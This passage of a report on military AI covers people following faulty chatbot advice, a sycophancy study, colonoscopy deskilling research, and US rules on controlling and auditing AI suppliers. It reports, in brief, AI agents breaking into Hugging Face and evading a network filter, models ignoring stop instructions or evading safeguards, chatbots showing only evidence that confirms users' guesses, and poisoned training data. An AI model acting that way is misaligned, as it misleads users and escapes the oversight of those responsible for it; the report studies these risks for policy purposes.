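| Form of advice | A verdict, friend or enemy | The same | An answer with an explanation |
| When it came | After a first answer | After a first answer | Whenever the participant asked |
| Wrong advice followed | About 8% of rounds with wrong advice | About 18% | About 80% of the times people consulted a faulty chatbot |
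| Accuracy lost to wrong advice | About 8 percentage points | About 18 | About 14 |

By this measure, Wharton's participants were between the cadets and the public. The tasks are too different for an exact ranking, but the cadets no longer look fundamentally different from the other groups.

The order probably matters too. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, so they could compare the two, while Wharton's participants could go straight to the chatbot. If this explains part of the difference, a headquarters could have analysts write down their own estimate before they open the AI's. That would take extra time, and none of these studies compared the two procedures directly.

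In the Wharton study, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to adopt its wrong answers, but in the aircraft experiment, attitudes to AI made no measurable difference. Perhaps people can set their attitudes aside more easily when they can check a wing tip against a picture than when they have to find the flaw in a persuasive explanation.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what users already believe. They asked 557 people to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

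Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers that fitted the true rule. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Batista and Griffiths gave it one of five sets of instructions:

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
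| Show sets that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | not reported separately |
| Show sets that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sets to show (the default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although 94% of them had not found the rule.

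Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should update a belief. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to how well *h* predicts the data, multiplied by how probable *h* was before:

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

Suppose the narrow guess allows 50 sets of numbers and the true rule allows 5,000. If each allowed set is equally likely, any set that fits the guess is 100 times as probable under the guess as under the true rule. If the sets were a random sample, a user who saw one that fitted the guess should multiply the odds in favour of the guess by 100, and after two, by 10,000. But the chatbot picked the sets because they fitted the guess, so they carry no new information about the rule. Even users who aren't lazy or biased will make this mistake if they assume that the chatbot's examples are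 representative.

Flattery seems to be a smaller problem than the chatbot's selection of what to show users. Users of the chatbot that praised them found the rule more often than users of the default one, although the paper doesn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

The task was abstract and took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. More people dropped out before their final rating in the random condition than in any other, which may have affected the confidence figures. But the difference in discovery rates between the random and default conditions is far too large to be due to chance.

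An intelligence analyst could be misled in the same way by genuine reports. Suppose she suspects that a militia moves its supplies only at night, and asks a chatbot for relevant reports. It returns reports of six night-time convoys and leaves out the daytime ones. She can check every report against its source, much as the cadets checked aircraft against their guide, and find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, she would have to look at reports the chatbot didn't choose, such as a random sample of all convoy sightings.

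Armed forces could test how their own staff behave by planting known errors and one-sided selections in exercises and recording each person's answer before and after they see the AI's. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects the people using it. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that, given the urgency of getting the models into use, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

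## The colonoscopy study and the loss of skill

People who check an AI's answers need to be able to do the task themselves, and they may lose that ability if the AI does it for them every day. One of the few direct measurements of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) compared how often experienced Polish doctors found growths in the bowel when working without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. They found growths in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The fall may be a sign of deskilling, but two other studies found no such fall.

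### Examinations with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the camera's video and marks possible adenomas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres installed the tool in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the appointment date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,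 and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be small. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had dropped by 31%.

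Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). These growths are rare, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been the less dangerous ones.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which a group that does unusually well in one period, partly through luck, tends to do worse in the next, with or without AI.

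### What else changed that winter

The trial randomised patients after the AI tool was introduced, but nobody randomly chose which doctors would get it. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, the researchers would have needed similar clinics that continued without it.

The patients also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work might have tired the doctors. But the added examinations partly replaced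 screening work, so the total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

The new mix of patients is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People who had been on a waiting list may have had milder symptoms and fewer growths. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also mentions seasonal variation as a possible cause. It found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

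Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead, for example by looking less carefully on days when no marks appeared on the screen. The difference affects the remedy, because a reminder might correct a habit but a lost skill needs retraining. Rogelberg (2025) reported that the results surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the AI.

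The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

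### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

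In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. For the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed.

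| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443 without AI | 4,712, half of them without AI | 5,013 over three phases |
| When they worked without AI | On days when the tool was off | In rooms without the tool | Before the tool arrived and after its removal |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |

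The experienced Norwegian doctors' estimated odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after the tool was removed than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small lasting loss is therefore possible, but the Polish estimate of a 31% reduction falls outside that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But the Japanese doctors also used AI alongside their unaided work for three years and did not get worse. Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival teams.

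Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors hardly relied on the tool, so they were unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The tool did not improve their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The loss could also be limited to small growths, since the Norwegian count excluded polyps under 5 millimetres and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

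Together, the three studies make deskilling plausible but don't establish how large it is or how long it lasts. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a reason to test people who use AI, but it doesn't reliably predict how much skill an intelligence analyst will lose.

### How a tool could wear down a skill

People keep a skill by using it and finding out how well they did. A detection tool can interfere with both. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI assistance. They fear that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for growths. Budzyń and colleagues cite a breast-cancer study in which doctors' detection got significantly worse when they expected AI support.

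The tool also takes away feedback. If it marks a growth before the doctor has noticed anything, the doctor can't tell whether they would have found it alone.

The loss can stay hidden for as long as the tool works. Suppose the tool finds a share *a* of all targets, a person working alone would find a share *h*, and their misses are unrelated. Together they find:

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

If the tool finds 90% of targets and the person finds 80%, the team finds 98%. If the person's detection rate falls to 50%, the team still finds 95%. The person's 30-point decline lowers the team's result by only 3 points, which a manager might attribute to a difficult month. The decline is even harder to notice with a better tool. The full 30 points appear only when the tool is unavailable, or when someone has tampered with it so that it misses the targets that matter.

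### Losing a skill and never learning it

When experts lose a skill, their earlier records can reveal the decline, and a refresher course may reverse it. Juniors who have always worked with AI may never have learned the skill, so their results over time would show no decline and might even improve. Detecting the problem would require comparing them with people who trained without the tool, and such people become scarce once everyone has it.

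An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* says that AI might become a crutch for colonoscopy trainees, hiding a lack of skill until they have to work without it. The Polish study cannot test this because all its doctors were experienced.

The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of detection after its removal were practically the same as at the start. So the doctors did not get worse, but they did not seem to learn anything lasting from the tool either. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and without a control group it is impossible to tell whether the doctors would have improved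 more by working unaided. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which makes the result less certain.

Military educators disagree about how much this matters for officers. Woessner (2026) argues in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education* that teachers must make sure AI does not replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Jim Lacey objects that these courses are not "grade school" and that officers already know how to read and write. Lacey has a point about basic literacy, but a captain who writes well may never have written an intelligence assessment or planned a brigade's movement. A course is one of the few places where officers can safely fail at these tasks.

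### From the clinic to a headquarters

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare their result with aviation, where they say excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Flying by hand depends heavily on coordination, so the comparison fits a drone pilot better than someone writing an intelligence assessment. The Wharton puzzle experiments are closer to office work, but they tested whether people accepted a chatbot's answers. They were too short to show whether months of using a chatbot would make people reason worse without it.

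Imagery analysis is the military job most like colonoscopy, because both involve searching video for something easily missed. A participant in an exercise described one case in War on the Rocks (2026). An AI monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. It ranked his camera feed below others. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and no alarm would have gone off. The author offers the case as an illustration, not proof, but it shows what a unit could lose if its analysts stopped examining footage themselves.

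Planning is different because officers do it less often and learn partly through the drafting. A staff that plans a river crossing once a year, for example, loses that year's practice if an AI writes the plan. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system worked on courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Denzel (2026) warns in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that such tools produce plausible plans that obscure where someone still has to exercise judgement. An officer who has never had to choose between two bad options may not notice that a plausible draft is already based on one of them.

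In targeting, Kahn describes AI as pushing sensing and elements of judgement deeper into the system. An officer who approves targets that an AI proposes practises approving, which is a separate skill from finding a target or working out what else might be in the building. Feedback is also lopsided, because a strike produces a damage report on the target that the AI chose but no report on any target it overlooked.

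There is little evidence that AI is deskilling soldiers. The West Point experiment was too short to show whether skills fade. For now, the argument relies mainly on comparisons with other professions and on officers' judgement.

### Probasco's warning and the problem of shared thinking

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote about the problem in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. According to *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), CSET's notice of the essay, she examines how the Pentagon's growing use of more capable AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgement. A hollowed-out force would still have its headquarters and briefings, but fewer of its officers could do the thinking that goes into the briefings. AI in training matters especially because officers who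 learn with it may have no earlier habits to return to.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, calls this "intellectual dependency". If AI frames the problems and generates the options, staff gradually stop analysing and start supervising outputs. The article describes the risk as slow atrophy rather than catastrophic failure.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They draw on the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that commanders develop this ability through practice and keep it through experience, and that automation bias replaces it with deference. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking that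 would let people recognise what those models miss.

Defense One quotes a similar warning that wide use of language models may homogenise users' thinking and marginalise "alternative voices and reasoning strategies". The quoted passage gives no figure for the size of the effect, but some arithmetic shows why even a moderate one would matter. Suppose *n* analysts each estimate the number of aircraft at an airbase. Their individual errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of σ, and the correlation between any two analysts' errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average is then:

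σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

If σ is 10 aircraft, the average of ten analysts' estimates has a typical error of about 3.2 aircraft when their errors are unrelated. If they all use the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 7.4. With 100 such analysts, it is still about 7.1.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

Van de Sande and colleagues view the Polish result more optimistically. They call it *skill reallocation*, meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor who spends less time scanning each frame for growths may spend more time exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent,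 degraded or misleading.

There is some evidence that patients benefit. HMP Global Learning Network reported a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. This study was also an observational comparison of two periods, so it has much the same weakness as the Polish study.

The net effect on detection depends on how much the tool helps and how often it is available. A review of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the tool and lose 6.0 without it, their overall detection rate rises as long as they have it for more than 43% of examinations.

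But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials may exaggerate the gain. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the trials compared AI-assisted doctors with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Subtracting the full 6.0-point drop leaves a gain of 2.1 points, and doctors would then need the tool for more than 74% of examinations to raise their overall detection rate. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the unaided 28.4% before the tool arrived. That difference could be chance, but taken at face value it would mean that detection would have fallen even if doctors had used the tool for every examination.

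Armed forces can rely less than hospitals on their AI tools being available. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. A model on the unit's own computer would avoid that problem, though it would still need power and working hardware. Armed forces can also lose a tool in a dispute with its supplier, as the Anthropic case showed. Average availability is misleading because an enemy will try to disable the tool when the unit most needs it.

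A sensible rule would separate skills by what people need them for. A staff officer can probably forget how to format a briefing without much harm, but still needs to know how to estimate whether a convoy can reach a bridge by dawn, because someone has to notice when the AI's timetable is impossible. This is true even if the AI never goes offline.

### Keeping a skill in use

Van de Sande and colleagues, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, propose regular sessions with the AI switched off, but the Polish data are a reason for caution. After the tool arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors did a similar share of examinations unaided and kept their skill, so the amount of unaided work may matter less than how people do it.

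Practice is more likely to help if people find out what they missed, so exercises with known answers are probably better than switching off the tool during normal work. Exercises are also safer, because turning off a drone detector at a real base to give the sentries practice could put the base at risk. For officer training in Europe, *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* recommends limits on automation and more emphasis on fieldcraft and critical thinking.

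People could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as the West Point cadets did. This keeps the skill in use on every case and gives managers a record they can later check against what turned out to be true. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori mention behavioural research suggesting that such "cognitive-forcing" techniques might help restore critical thinking. Recording judgements first takes time, so a headquarters might do it only for a sample of cases or for the decisions with the most serious consequences.

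Neither measure shows whether people still have the skill. To check that, van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. An 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one requires about 820 examinations in each period, but the average doctor in the study did about 42 before the tool was introduced. Military testers can use smaller tests because they can plant a target in every item. If an analyst used to find 80% of planted vehicles and now finds 60%, two tests of about 80 items each would give the same chance of detecting the fall.

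A unit should run the first of those tests before it adopts the tool. Many units that already use GenAI.mil have missed that chance. They could compare heavy users with colleagues who rarely use AI, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Testing new arrivals on their first day and again a year later, with the AI switched off both times, would be better.

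## The United States memorandum NSPM-11 and the Senate reporting bill

Testing a model and the people who use it takes time, but in 2026 the US government told its armed forces to adopt new models faster. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January, required the department to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones available) within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy left the details to later guidance. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements, except those that Congress has written into law.

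On 5 June President Trump followed with an order to all the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order is mainly about who controls an AI model in use. In October, news emerged of a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers report security problems to the Pentagon.

### The four parts of the memorandum

Trump divided the policy in NSPM-11 into four parts. A presidential memorandum binds federal officials but not companies, so its terms reach a supplier only when officials write them into a contract. Officials will probably do this, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

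| Part | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models "without delay" |
| Adaptation | Adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers; customise or build models where security or the mission rules out a commercial one |
| Assurance | Make sure that models are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, test them, and prevent outsiders from disabling them or secretly changing them |
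| Accountability | Not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance; hold commanders and agency heads responsible for this |

Assurance covers four properties. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. For example, a translation model might be reliable on clear recordings but not robust enough to handle radio static. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what the system does and correct it.

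Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". He did not set a minimum number of suppliers or require each unit to have a working alternative. The same deadline applied to a joint strategy for assurance, standard test methods and a training curriculum. An updated policy on autonomous weapons and a classified annex were due a month earlier.

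The memorandum sets no deadline for adopting a newly released model. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires deployment within a month, but that requirement comes from the January strategy. The memorandum does not repeat or cancel it.

### Who may change or disable a model

After its dispute with Anthropic, the administration wanted to prevent suppliers from interfering with a model during an operation. Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

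The phrase about approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a supplier must not be able to switch a model off even with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which nobody can disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval. A contract should settle which rule applies, because a supplier might need to shut down a model that an attacker has taken over.

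A contractual clause also can't remove a supplier's capability to shut down a model that runs on the supplier's own servers. It can only make a shutdown expensive for the supplier. To remove the capability, the Pentagon would have to run the model on machines that the supplier can't reach. On a strict reading, the rule therefore excludes supplier-run services from any mission that depends on them, although officials could read "contractual clauses" as permission to rely on a supplier's promise.

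The word "materially" has no definition. A new set of weights would surely count as a material change, but a revised safety filter might not, even though it could make the model refuse a request that it accepted the day before. Buyers could avoid disputes by listing the changes that need approval, such as any change to the weights, their numerical precision, the filters or the standing instructions.

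Requiring approval for every change could also delay urgent repairs. If a supplier discovers on a Saturday night that attackers can extract users' documents through its model, the safest course may be to fix the model immediately and notify the Pentagon at the same time. A contract could allow this in emergencies. It would also need to cover cases like OpenAI's pause in September, because a company that stopped running a model that had become unsafe would otherwise break the rule if armed forces depended on it.

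To enforce the rule, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including subcontractors. An agency can grant itself a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Ending the contract is an odd remedy because the Pentagon would lose the model, which is what it fears. The threat deters a supplier only if the Pentagon can manage without that supplier. A one-year waiver may be too short to find a replacement, since the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic.

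Having several suppliers under contract makes the threat more credible. Eight firms signed agreements in May, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026): SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. However, some of them mainly sell cloud computing or chips, so the Pentagon did not gain eight interchangeable models.

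### The case for speed and the shortage of testers

Trump argued that rival states are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that national security staff should have models as good as those available to the public. Waiting to adopt a newer model has drawbacks. The newer model may make fewer mistakes, and staff without a good official tool may paste sensitive text into a public one.

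Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. They report that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure the speed of targeting and don't show how many of the targets were correct.

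They complain that the Pentagon went from one supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight without a matching increase in testing facilities, staff or legal capacity. They also write that Trump made assurance one of his four parts without naming an office responsible for it or directing any money to it.

The criticism is partly right. Trump ordered the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write the assurance strategy and submit the test methods. But he named nobody to run the tests on each new model or to decide whether it passes. He also called for an AI test range and for research into reliability, both "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means Congress would have to fund them. A president can't appropriate money by memorandum, but Trump could have told agencies to set aside some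 of their existing funds.

Suppose five suppliers each release a new model every three months, and a full assessment takes six weeks. The Pentagon would need the capacity to assess 20 models a year, with an average of about 2.3 assessments under way at any time (20 × 6/52). Doubling the number of suppliers would double the work. None of these assessments would finish within 30 days, so the department would have to shorten them or adopt each model before it had the results. It could reduce the danger by releasing a model for light office work after a month and withholding it from targeting until testing was complete.

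Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing is also self-defeating, because if nobody knows how a model fails, its users learn to distrust it and work around it. They also worry that users may defer too much to a model that produces precise coordinates and a ranked list. The same unit could do both, accepting all of a model's output until a serious mistake and very little of it afterwards.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements and has the government develop its own ways to test models it can't build. He wants Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law and fund independent evaluation. In the same piece, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who also worked on the West Point study, sees more continuity with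 President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts whether this administration will follow its own rules on accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a sharper break, from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

The department's record on deadlines is also a reason for caution. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their progress by mid-August.

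### What the Senate bill would make suppliers report

The published memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, and it does not require suppliers to report incidents. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed such a requirement in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Vincent reported the bill's terms on 8 October.

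The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The companies would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to disclose any sabotage, theft or unauthorised access, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being asked. The last category would presumably cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and got past a network filter in September.

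| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |
| Certify that its earlier disclosures are still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

The seven-day limit starts only when the company concludes that a problem is material. For example, engineers might notice on 1 March that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, investigate until 5 April, when they conclude that the problem is material, and report it on 12 April. The company would have met the deadline, but the Pentagon would have used the model for six weeks without knowing about the problem. Requiring a short preliminary notice would remove much of this delay but would also produce many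 false alarms.

The $100 million threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. These would exceed the threshold if the rules count a contract's maximum value, but perhaps not if they count money spent. A small company that adapts a model for one brigade would not be covered, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous to that brigade. A developer whose open-weight model a unit downloads would not be covered either, because it has no contract.

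Banks argues that the reports would give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats. Gillibrand warns that the Pentagon is moving towards deploying very powerful technology "without commonsense guardrails". Their approach uses the Pentagon's buying power to require some transparency before Congress agrees on general rules for the industry.

Compulsory reporting is open to two serious objections. A Pentagon database listing who can access each company's weights, along with its models' known weaknesses, would be extremely useful to a foreign spy. Reporting could also penalise honest companies. Under Trump's memorandum, a company risks termination for a pattern of conduct, and a supplier that searches hard for faults and reports 30 may look worse than one that barely looks and reports three. The rules would work better if they protected companies that report promptly and penalised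 only those that hide a problem.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The senators' best chance of passing the bill quickly was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal, and outsiders could not check whether the senators had succeeded because congressional leaders had not yet released the act's final text. People familiar with the talks expected the text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The leaders had agreed to attach three bills on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so they were willing to add separate measures.

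The House had already passed a related measure in its version of the defence act, which it approved by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The measure would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems with AI across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme is mainly for managing faults in the AI the department uses, and MeriTalk mentions no 72-hour limit or 90-day certification for suppliers.

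The House committee's bill also included a framework for deploying models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee called for a department-wide system for using AI agents (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Many lawmakers therefore shared the administration's wish for speed. But a vote to begin debating the Senate's version failed on 14 July, and in mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

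In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) proposed a weaker measure than the Banks–Gillibrand bill. The Pentagon would write guidance to help AI contractors guard against spies and disloyal employees. The measure has no $100 million threshold, so it would reach many more companies, but they would not have to follow the guidance or report anything. Banks also joined Senator Adam Schiff in submitting an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means it is available for a later vote.

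If the final act leaves the bill out, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help Gillibrand, but the new majority has not settled on an approach to AI.

The outcome matters because the Barrier Removal Board can waive a reporting rule that exists only as Pentagon policy, but not one that Congress has made law.

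### What the Pentagon could check for itself

Some of these duties produce evidence that the Pentagon's own staff can examine. For others, the Pentagon would have to trust the supplier or send an inspector.

| Duty | What the buyer can check | What rests on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved changes (NSPM-11) | Whether a file on its own machines has changed | Whether a model on the supplier's servers has changed |
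| No power to disable (NSPM-11) | Whether an installed model still runs with outside connections cut | Whether the supplier will keep its own servers running |
| Several suppliers (NSPM-11) | Whether a unit can finish its work with a second model | Whether the suppliers share data, hosts or components |
| Disclosure of access (Senate bill) | Very little without visiting the company | Who can reach the weights and training |
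| Incident reports (Senate bill) | When a report arrived | When the company found the problem, and whether it left others out |
| 90-day certification (Senate bill) | Whether it arrived on time | Whether it is complete and true |

Cutting the connections is an easy test, but it should last longer than a few hours. Testers should also set the system's clock forward, because a model whose licence expires in March will still run in January.

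A supplier's certification still has some value. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so an executive who has to sign a certificate every 90 days has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true. But if an outsider has slipped a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data without the supplier noticing, the supplier could honestly certify that it has found nothing wrong. A model updated monthly will also have changed about three times between certificates.

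If Congress adopts both the bill and the House's programme, the Pentagon could use its own fault reports to estimate how many faults suppliers leave out. For example, if users independently find 20 faults in a model and the supplier reports 30, with 12 on both lists, the supplier has reported 60% of the faults that users found. If that share holds for all faults, the model has about 50 (30 / 0.6). The two lists together cover 38 of them, leaving 12 unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method probably overstates how thoroughly suppliers report faults, because an obvious fault is likely to appear on both lists and a well-hidden backdoor on neither.

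Outside auditors might help too. On 3 December the White House announced that by the end of the month SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment comes from a voluntary accord, and each company will choose its own auditor. CNA's account doesn't mention any duty to show the results to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could require them in its contracts.

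### What the rules ask of users

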